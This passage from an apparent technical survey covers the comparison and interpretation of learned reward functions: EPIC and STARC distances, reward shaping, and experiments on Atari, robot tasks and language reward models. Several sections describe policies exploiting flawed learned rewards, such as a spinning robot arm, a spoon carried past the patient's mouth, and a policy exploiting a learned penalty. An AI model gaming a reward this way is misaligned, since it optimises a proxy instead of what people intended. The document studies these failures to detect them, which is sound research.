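Positive scaling, on the other hand, changes the optimal policy in RLHF, so two reward models can rank all answers identically and still produce different policies. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty strength β. In the earlier example with β = 1, doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the better answer's probability under the optimal policy from 0.73 to 0.88.

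### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Many differences between reward functions don't affect the behaviour they favour, so a useful measure of distance has to exclude them. Subtracting one table of rewards from another doesn't do this, since the two tables in the worked example differ by up to 5 points but are equivalent. Subtraction can also make opposite reward functions look similar. A reward function with tiny values differs very little from its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

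Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure to replace the usual test of training a policy and watching it, which can miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user ranks three destinations as home, office, airport, and the learned reward ranks them as home, airport, office. An agent trained on the learned reward goes home, as it should. If the road home closes, it drives to the airport, the user's last choice.

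Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. The first step is to canonicalise each reward function, which means converting it to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

Here A, S and S' stand for a random action and two independent random states. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s,a,s') and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The next term cancels changes in the potential of s' in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

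If all three states in the worked example are equally likely, and any step that ends in G counts as entering it, the canonical reward is −1/3 for moving from A to B and 2/3 for moving from B to G. These values are the same whether the calculation starts from rewards of 0 and 1 or 4.5 and −4.

The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, and convert it to a distance:

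D_EPIC(R₁,R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Positive scaling does not change correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated canonical rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

The averages in the formula include steps the agent can't take, such as a jump from A straight to G. Gleave and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a step impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But a learned network's training data doesn't include such steps, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the network's outputs for them are inaccurate. That paper proposes DARD, a distance that relies on steps closer to what is physically possible. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) illustrate the problem with a grid of 10 by 10 squares. It has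 at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their variant adds more averages to the formula to handle sparse samples better.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to EPIC on different grounds in *STARC*. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return a policy loses by optimising the wrong reward. But their limit grows with the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically.

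STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that avoids both problems by taking the environment into account. It removes S'-redistribution as well as potential shaping, divides each result by its size, and measures how far apart they are. One way to do the removal uses a value function V^π(s), the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, as the potential:

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

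where S' is now drawn from the states to which action a really leads. A STARC distance d is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of π under R₁, and suppose optimising R₂ moves the agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ scores at least as highly. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂)

for some constant U. The loss is a limited share of the full range of returns. There is also a matching lower bound with another constant L: for any two rewards, some such pair of policies loses at least L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance could have a lower bound in every environment, since in some environments all policies earn the same. STARC escapes this because it is computed separately for each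 environment.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, DARD 0.782, and a comparable STARC distance 0.856. The distances are harder to compute in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact negative of the true reward. The estimates ranked the test rewards correctly, but 0.90 alone would not have shown that the copy was equivalent. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing a value function can take about as much work as training a policy, and these distances were supposed to make that training unnecessary.

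All these distances compare two reward functions, so they can test whether a learned reward is correct only when the other function is the true reward. But people learn rewards mainly for tasks where nobody can write the true reward down, so the distances are mostly used on benchmarks. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports EPIC distances for reward models that score images, using test environments where the true reward is known.

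When there is no reference reward function to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by their distance from each other and trusting larger groups more, because several methods arrived at similar answers. This works only if the models make independent errors. The ten open language reward models that Christian and colleagues studied all started from one of two families of base models, so their agreement could easily come from a shared bias.

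### Searching for a simpler equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the same theory without a reference reward. If many reward functions are equivalent to the learned one, a researcher can search among them for the one that is easiest to understand and look at that instead:

r' = the function r̂ with the lowest cost J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r.

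This should help other tools too, since a saliency map picks up harmless differences as readily as important ones, as Michaud and colleagues observed.

Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. They leave the scale alone because their plots can display any range. For the cost, they use two ideas of simplicity. A sparse reward is close to zero on most steps, so the reader only has to look at a few of them. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow the trend. The costs are averages over a set of steps:

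J_sparse = E[f(r_t)] and J_smooth = E[f(r_t − r_{t+1})],

where f(z) is either |z| or log(1 + |z|). A reward can be easy to understand without being sparse or smooth, so they suggest computing several versions and showing them all.

The search uses ordinary gradient descent, adjusting the potential Φ until the objective stops falling. Φ is a table with one entry per state in small environments and a small neural network in larger ones. The algorithm needs only the outputs of the learned reward function, so it works on any kind of model.

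Their first tests used a 10-by-10 grid and hand-written rewards. One reward gave 1 for a goal square in the corner, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. The goal and the path are hard to see in plots of the disguised rewards, but preprocessing recovered something close to the original reward in every case.

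Learned rewards gave worse results. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the same two tasks, using either artificial expert demonstrations or artificial preferences. The models trained on preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

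They also tried mountain car, a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. They trained one reward model on preferences that followed the true reward and another on preferences that followed a shaped version, to imitate people who already give credit for progress. Because the task has infinitely many possible steps, they plotted each model's reward over time while an expert policy drove. Preprocessing made both curves much simpler, especially the second, and the sparse cost worked better than the smooth one. Some noise remained, but when they shaped the true reward directly and preprocessed it, they recovered clean curves, so they concluded that the noise was probably real error in the learned models. In a raw plot, complexity that has no effect on the best policy looks like mistakes that might affect it, and the method separates the two.

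The choice of steps matters because a search over too few of them can hide the preference for the goal. In the worked example, adding shaping with Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0 to the original reward makes the reward 0 for moving from A to B and from B to G. If the search considers only the path to the goal, this is the simplest reward possible, and its plot is a flat line. The preference for the goal shows up only off the path, where staying at B now has a reward of −0.1. In the grids, the search considered all possible steps, which protects against this. In mountain car, it considered only the kind of steps in the plots.

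Jenner and Gleave point out that equivalence concerns the optimal policy, but a real training run may not find that policy. Shaping can make it easier or harder to learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on certain learning algorithms as starting them with different estimates of how good each action is. A policy trained on the raw reward might therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. In another respect, Jenner and Gleave's definition of equivalence is too strict, because it requires the same optimal policies no matter how the environment responds to actions. A designer who knows some facts about the environment could allow more changes to the reward and perhaps find a simpler one.

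### What carries over to language reward models

Nobody seems to have published a version of this search for a language reward model. For models that score whole answers, there is little to search, because the only shaping available is the offset c(x). The sparse cost with f(z) = |z| is lowest when c(x) shifts the median score for each prompt to zero, so preprocessing amounts to centring the scores. That is worth doing before comparing scores across prompts, but it doesn't simplify how the score depends on the answer, which is the hard part.

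The theory also affects how to interpret measurements inside the network. A feature that responds to the topic of the prompt may add a large amount to the score, so it will look important under attribution. If it adds the same amount for every answer to that prompt, it is part of c(x) and has no effect on which answer wins. Researchers can avoid overrating such features by attributing the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt instead of a single score.

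Whether a change to the reward function is harmless depends on how developers use the model. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order within each prompt makes no difference. RLHF with a penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Rewards for individual tokens or reasoning steps leave much more room for shaping. Suppose the state is the text so far, there is no discounting, and three tokens earn 3, −1 and 2. If Φ of each unfinished text is minus the reward collected up to that point, the shaped rewards are 0, 0 and 4. This works for any token-level reward because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, and every way of spreading a total of 4 over the three tokens leads to the same optimal policy. A coloured map of token rewards may therefore show a penalty on a token that the optimal policy has no reason to avoid.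 If people labelled the individual steps, step scores can still be evidence about those labels.

Researchers do use potential shaping to train language models. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping term to a reward model's score. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predicted length to give feedback during an answer. It warns that the guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes while the policy is learning.

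## Experiments where the true reward is known

Researchers can use new inputs to test whether a reward model follows a particular rule, but they need a correct reward to decide whether that rule is a mistake. In games and simulated robotics, the correct reward is a few lines of code. Researchers can use that code to label training data, train a network to reproduce the labels, interpret the network, and check their interpretation against the code. They can also train a policy on the network's output and measure how much true reward the policy gets. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024, and most used networks far smaller than current language reward models.

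### A wrong rule that did no harm

Michaud and colleagues trained networks to output the true reward directly, using steps taken by an expert policy. This task is easier than learning from people because the labels contain no errors and the networks don't have to infer rewards from comparisons. The networks still learned rules that differed from those in the code that defined the true reward.

In the gridworld CoinFlipGoal, an agent moves towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, chosen at random for each episode. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. For each move, the network receives images of the states before (s) and after (s'). The environment's code finds the goals in s and checks whether the agent covers one of them in s'.

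Gradient saliency maps showed that the network's output was sensitive mainly to the pixels in s', so it could not be using the rule in the code. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it followed a simpler one: output 0 if a goal is visible in s', and 1 otherwise. This gives the right answer throughout CoinFlipGoal, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent is on top of it. They tested the guess with hand-made images that the game would never produce:

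| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | A large negative number |

The guessed rule fits the results for no goal and for two goals, but it is only roughly right, because it predicts 0 when there are many goals. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network penalises visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

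They then built a second environment, TwoGoals, with goals in both corners. In this environment, the network from CoinFlipGoal output about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative values instead of 0 otherwise. Policies trained on these incorrect rewards still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

The theory of equivalent rewards suggests why. The learned reward in TwoGoals is roughly the true reward scaled down, minus a constant. Reaching a goal still scores higher than any other move, and the small penalty for every other move only encourages the agent to reach a goal sooner.

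The same rule would fail badly in some other environments. Michaud and colleagues describe one, which they did not build, where an object removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn a true return of 0. The example shows that knowing the rule lets a researcher predict failures that ordinary testing would miss.

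### The score display in Seaquest

The same researchers trained reward models on two Atari games, where the true reward is 1 whenever the player scores and 0 otherwise. They used occlusion maps, since objects in these games cover many pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, blurring the ball usually changed the model's output most. In the submarine game Seaquest, blurring the score display usually had the largest effect.

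The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting any change in the score's pixels, without reading the digits or recognising a submarine. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. The occlusion maps had correctly indicated which model depended on the display. To see how much this mattered for behaviour, the researchers trained policies for 10 million steps in each setting and measured their true returns:

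| Game | Score on screen | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Without the display, the return from the learned Seaquest reward fell from 712 to 540, and the return from the true reward fell from 1,746 to 934. The occlusion map had predicted damage to the learned reward, but its return fell by a smaller share than the true reward's, even though it had lost its main source of information. In Breakout, where the reward model's output hadn't changed, the return from the learned reward fell by 37 percent, compared with 24 percent in Seaquest. The paper gives no margins of error for these returns, so the exact percentages may not mean much.

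Even with the score on screen, policies trained on the learned rewards achieved about 40 percent of the return of policies trained on the true reward. The maps did not reveal this problem. The Breakout map, for example, highlighted the ball, as the map of a sensible reward function would.

Saliency maps and counterfactuals thus revealed that the model had learned the wrong algorithm, but not whether this mattered. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to the tools treating every change in output as equally important. Rescaling all the rewards is harmless, for example, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may greatly change the policy even if the two numbers change only slightly. They therefore called for tools that account for which rewards are equivalent, which Jenner and Gleave attempted by searching for a simpler equivalent reward. Michaud and colleagues also warned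 that a clean result does not prove safety, since these methods can miss faults as well as flag harmless differences.

### Accurate reward models that produced useless policies

The wrong rules in these games did limited damage, and the networks had learned from exact rewards. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied networks trained on comparisons, as in RLHF, and found much worse failures. It used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

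The researchers took an expert policy, mixed in varying amounts of random action to get both good and bad behaviour, and used the true reward to decide which of two trajectories was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such pairs and tested it on pairs from other trajectories. Then they trained one set of policies on the true reward and another on the learned reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policies trained on true reward | Success of policies trained on learned reward |
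|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failures therefore came from errors in the learned reward, not from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

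Tien and colleagues trace these errors to causal confusion, in which a network relies on spurious features. (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.) In Feeding, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's (spoon minus mouth) was almost as good a guide as the distance between them. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so it scored a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the patient's head higher than one that fed the patient.

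In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and how forcefully the arm moves, but the reward network also received the arm's joint angles and velocities. In the training data, states with high velocity had slightly higher rewards. When the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved dramatically. Removing irrelevant inputs did not seem to help in Feeding, where the true reward does depend on the misleading input but the network used it in the wrong way.

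The saliency map for Reacher shows why it is hard to audit a reward model before training a policy. The map showed only a slight positive slope for velocity, which is easy to dismiss. However, spinning produces velocities far outside the training data. A slope of 0.1, for example, adds 0.1 to the reward at a velocity of 1 and 10 at a velocity of 100. Tien and colleagues recognised the slope's importance by comparing the map with the range of velocities the trained policy produced. An auditor without a policy would have to test extreme inputs deliberately.

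The researchers simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller, including one who follows the Bradley–Terry model and one who skips a pair when both trajectories are bad. Reward models trained on these two labellers' choices were at least as accurate on test pairs as a model trained on perfect choices, but led to far worse policies. In theory, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry choices give more information about the reward than perfect choices do, but a network trained on a limited sample of them still led to a worse policy.

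Even a direct comparison with the true reward could mislead. Tien and colleagues computed the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, and found that noisy labels gave a reward closer to the truth than perfect labels did on the steps used to train the reward model, but further from it on the steps that the new policies visited. The noisy reward models had learned to imitate the true reward where they had data, and their errors were in the places where optimisation drove the policy.

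A reward model's input also has to include what the labeller judges. When the researchers removed the food particles from the reward model's input in Feeding, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted input still succeeded 99.0 percent of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

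Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the reward model's training data, much as RLHF penalises distance from the reference policy. The penalty came from a second learned network. Performance got even worse, and the policy found ways to exploit the penalty as well as the reward.

### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training a policy, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together. Researchers usually judge the result of this second method by how well the policy behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argued that this test is not enough to evaluate the learned reward. The reward model only has to give useful guidance to one policy at each stage of that policy's training, so it may be useless for training a new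 policy from scratch.

They test the finished reward model by freezing it, training a randomly initialised policy on it, and measuring that policy's true return. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner, and when the relearner does badly they call it a relearning failure. An earlier study of Atari games used the same procedure but devoted only half a page to it.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Samplers with more training ran better, but the relearners trained on the resulting reward models ran worse, so ranking the reward models by their samplers' performance would have put them in the wrong order.

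The researchers suspect that the comparisons had become too one-sided. A well-trained sampler produces mostly good running, so the reward model is trained on few clips of bad running or of the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts with the behaviour that is missing. The shorter runs produced more varied clips, which supports this explanation, but a simple 10-by-10 grid showed no such effect. In that grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward rose after 400,000 steps but the relearners did no worse, so here too a measurable error did not affect behaviour.

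The cause of failure was visible in a second environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The sampler rarely visited the outer half, so the comparisons barely constrained the learned rewards there. Some networks happened to give a few outer squares more reward than any inner square. Relearners were drawn to those squares, and some earned almost no true reward.

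Averaging five separately trained networks solved the problem in this environment. Their errors on unvisited squares differed, so the average had lower false peaks, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual test would not have revealed the benefit.

These results strengthen the case for examining the reward itself, since a reward that produces one well-behaved policy can still fail when used to train another. In a grid, a researcher can plot the reward for all 400 squares and look for false peaks, but can't do the same for every possible answer to a prompt.

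### Generating counterfactuals by search

Making counterfactuals by hand takes time, and researchers can only use them to test for faults they already suspect. Wehner and colleagues tried to automate the work. Each of their explanations consists of two short trajectories that start from the same state but continue with different actions, and the average reward the learned function gives each one. If a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, the user can infer that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

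The difficulty is choosing which pair to show. Wehner and colleagues took six criteria from research on explanations, scaled each to lie between 0 and 1, and added them up with adjustable weights:

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike the ones the user has already seen |
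| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | An alternative with high reward, since a trained policy would be likely to produce it |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The criteria conflict. For example, large differences in reward tend to come from long and dissimilar trajectories, which score poorly on sparsity and proximity. The researchers therefore adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to look for good compromises.

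The search builds a tree from each state of the original trajectory, in which every branch is an action, including stopping. In each round it selects a promising place in the tree, adds an action, continues with random actions until the trajectory ends, and scores the resulting pair by the six criteria. It then uses this score to update its estimates of the earlier actions. After ten rounds it commits to the best next action and repeats the process from the new state. Finally, it keeps the best pair from all the starting points.

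Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a grid that represents a burning building. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations, then generated explanations of it in three ways: by tree search, by a simpler method that departs from the original trajectory and then follows the policy, and at random. Explanations from tree search averaged 1.44 in quality, compared with 1.32 for the simpler method and 1.10 for those generated at random. Tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation, and the simpler method took about 5.

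The researchers trained a small neural network on 800 explanations as a stand-in for human users. It learned to predict the average reward from 46 hand-chosen features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued. The researchers then measured how well its predictions for unseen trajectories correlated with the learned function's output. Explanations from the tree search worked best on average and random ones much worse, but no correlation was above 0.60, which corresponds to 36 percent of the variance. The researchers suggest that there were too few examples, that the features left out relevant information, or that the learned reward was hard to understand because it often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

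Across 30 sets of weights, emphasis on validity was associated with the most informative explanations, while emphasis on sparsity had little effect or a negative one. This may not hold for people, who can follow only a few features at once, whereas a neural network can compare dozens. Short trajectories may therefore be much more valuable to a human user. The experiment involved no human users and only one learned reward function.

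The test also made little use of the known true reward. It measured whether the explanations conveyed what the learned function computes, not whether they exposed its errors. Someone could predict a faulty reward perfectly and still not notice that it was faulty. The method is limited to trajectories that the environment allows, which makes the examples easier to interpret but rules out inputs like the image without a goal that exposed the wrong rule in CoinFlipGoal.

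### Looking for a known reward inside a policy

In 2023, Marks and colleagues applied the known-reward design to language models. In the test described earlier, a word lexicon supplies the true reward for film reviews, and a probe estimates the feedback implied by a fine-tuned model's activations. The networks they probed are policies, although the paper's code repository is called "Interpreting-Reward-Models". The lexicon task used a fixed formula as its reward, and the other tasks used direct preference optimisation, so none of them involved a separately trained reward model. The results concern what a policy retains of the feedback, which may differ from what a reward model learns.

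The probe recovered very little of the detail in the lexicon. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Tau was 0.042 for Pythia-70m, 0.093 for Pythia-160m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m, and only the result for Pythia-160m was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe and the lexicon order a random pair of words the same way about 55 percent of the time, if there are no ties. That is only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance, although Marks and colleagues call the correlation high.

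The probes did better at telling positive words from negative ones. They gave the correct sign to 76 to 82 percent of positive words and 84 to 92 percent of negative ones. One error was "precious", which the lexicon rates 2.7 and the probe for GPT-Neo-125m estimated at −0.81. The probes were more accurate for words that the fine-tuned model generated often. This may be because the policy had learned little about the reward for rare words, or because the probe had too little data on them.

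For two simpler tasks, the researchers fine-tuned four models to be helpful and harmless, and separately to be toxic, then trained probes only to classify feedback as positive or negative. The probes were at least 99.80 percent accurate in every case. But another language model had created the positive and negative examples by grading texts for toxicity, danger and bias and rewriting them. As with "great" and "awful", the activations may reflect ordinary knowledge of language, so the informative comparison would be with a probe on the same model before fine-tuning. The baseline reported for the lexicon task, a regression with random weights, doesn't rule this out.

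Switching off features provided more direct evidence. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe the autoencoder features and identify those related to positive sentiment, then set those features to zero. The average reward of the text fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. In two of the three models, the features contributed somewhat to behaviour that earned reward. This experiment does not show whether fine-tuning created that contribution.

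### From known rewards to human judgements

Later studies of language reward models often have no true reward to check against. He et al., for example, test a proposed explanation by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the scores move as predicted, the explanation describes the reward model correctly. But the test doesn't show whether the behaviour deserves a reward, so the researchers still have to pick out the explanations that seem unrelated to answer quality.

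Planting a known flaw is a compromise between these designs. A researcher could alter the preference data so that a reward model learns to favour some harmless phrase, then check whether an interpretation method finds it. The rest of the reward would remain unknown, but the researcher would know one correct finding. *SAFER* has some elements of this design. It trains reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and compares changes to the preference data guided by autoencoder features with changes made at random or according to score differences. But the features determine which data to change, so this tests whether the features matter for what a model learns. A stricter test would hide the planted flaw from the people doing the interpretation and include some models without one, to count false alarms.

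Even a successful test of that kind would leave some questions about real reward models open, because simulated labellers judge by one formula and make errors of a known type. Real labellers, such as those for InstructGPT, often disagree with each other, and some of their disagreements may reflect different values rather than mistakes. When values differ, there is no single true reward, so a gap between the reward model and one person's judgement isn't necessarily a fault.

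Tien and colleagues could remove joint velocities because these were separate input numbers that the reward formula didn't use. A language reward model has no separate inputs for length, confidence or politeness, and each of these can be part of a good answer to one prompt and irrelevant to another.

Tien and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, from random weights, so it learned about the task only from the comparisons. A language reward model instead starts from a pretrained language model, and may have biases that aren't in its preference data. Experiments with small networks can't estimate how common those biases are or how easily a given tool would find them.

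The failure rates also can't be applied to RLHF, because the robot policies started from random behaviour and usually had no penalty for leaving the training data, whereas a language policy starts from a fine-tuned model and normally has such a penalty. The penalty should make extreme failures such as the spinning arm less likely, but the risk grows as developers weaken the penalty or train for longer.

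A warning about accuracy does carry over. RewardBench, like the tests in the robot experiments, measures accuracy only on existing pairs. A robot arm trained with a reward model that was right on 97 percent of such pairs still learned to spin, because the pairs contained nothing like the behaviour that optimisation would produce.

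## Scoring every one-token answer

A benchmark made of existing pairs leaves almost all possible answers untested. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested every possible one-token answer, using a method they later named exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", attached each token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The tokens include whole words, parts of words, fragments of code, emoji and blank space.

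Each token needs its own run of the network, so one prompt takes up to 256,000 runs. Two-token answers would take more than 65 billion. The single-token search is exhaustive, so it is certain to find the best and worst answers. The prompt's unknown offset c(x) doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect the average scores, which ranged from about −30 to 17 across the ten models.

A policy also gives every token a number, and it takes less computation because one run produces the whole list. That number is the probability that the answer begins with the token, so uninformative words such as "The" rank high, whereas a reward model scores each token as if it were the whole answer.

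### What the ten models ranked highest and lowest

Two of the ten open models came from the same developer, who used the same preference data for both. Their rankings still differed greatly at both ends:

| | Gemma-based model (2 billion parameters) | Llama-based model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
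| Lowest scores | Words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" | Mostly fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse" |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.) Christian and colleagues interpreted the lowest scores as signs that the first model was shaped more by training for harmlessness and the second more by training for helpfulness. But the two models share preference data, which counts against that explanation.

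Both models also gave very low scores to some names of identity groups. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all tokens in the Llama-based model, and "blacks" was near the bottom in the Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety data, so the models learned to penalise any mention of the groups. Their explanation is plausible, but the training data is too poorly documented to check it easily. Hate-speech detectors have a similar fault when they flag harmless sentences that contain the word "Muslim".

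In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher, so the models distinguished between good answers more clearly than between bad ones. Christian and colleagues examined this further using words that experts had rated as positive or negative. In eight of the ten models, the score changed more between a mildly and a strongly positive word than between a mildly and a strongly negative one. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the pattern reversed in five of the ten models.

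They compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to an option's merits when asked which to choose and to its faults when asked which to reject. They worry that because labellers are normally asked for the better answer, reward models may be insensitive to degrees of harm. The one-word results have a simpler explanation, though. "Bad" and "atrocious" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently. Differences among very low scores also have little effect on an optimal policy in RLHF, which would hardly ever write any of those answers.

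Many tokens scored badly for both the "best" and "worst" questions, while "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both, so the two sets of scores were not simple opposites. A policy trained on such scores might learn to give evasive answers whatever the question.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence that frequency itself raises scores is therefore good for "worst" and weak for "best". The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the pretrained language model, which was originally trained to predict likely words.

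### Comparison with human rankings

These rankings only compare reward models with each other. To compare them with people, Christian and colleagues used about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The researchers had the reward models score the same items, which averaged about two words each, as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

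Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and the human one averaged 0.29 (about 65 percent of pairs in the same order) and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two reward models, it averaged 0.55 (about 78 percent). The models agreed with each other more than with the website's users, but they did not all rank the same item first. "Unconditional love" came first in five of them, "Sports bra" in another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in ArmoRM.

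Agreement with people was better among the 100 items that people ranked highest (0.19) than among the 100 lowest (0.08). Some individual differences were very large:

| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The website is a rough standard because its users are volunteers who don't represent any population, they see pictures, and "Which do you rank higher?" can mean many things. We therefore can't use a tau of 0.29 to measure how badly reward models represent human values. The low rank of "Black people" is harder to dismiss because the same kind of result appeared in the one-token search.

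### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) asked whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider difference between Gemma and Llama. The earlier evidence was mixed. On its own, the choice of base model explained 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but it added very little once the researchers accounted for the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard.

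The new study used the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It replaced informal reading of the top tokens with two word lists from psychology. The first covers the "Big Two" dimensions of agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second covers words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

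For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for negative questions, as they should if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

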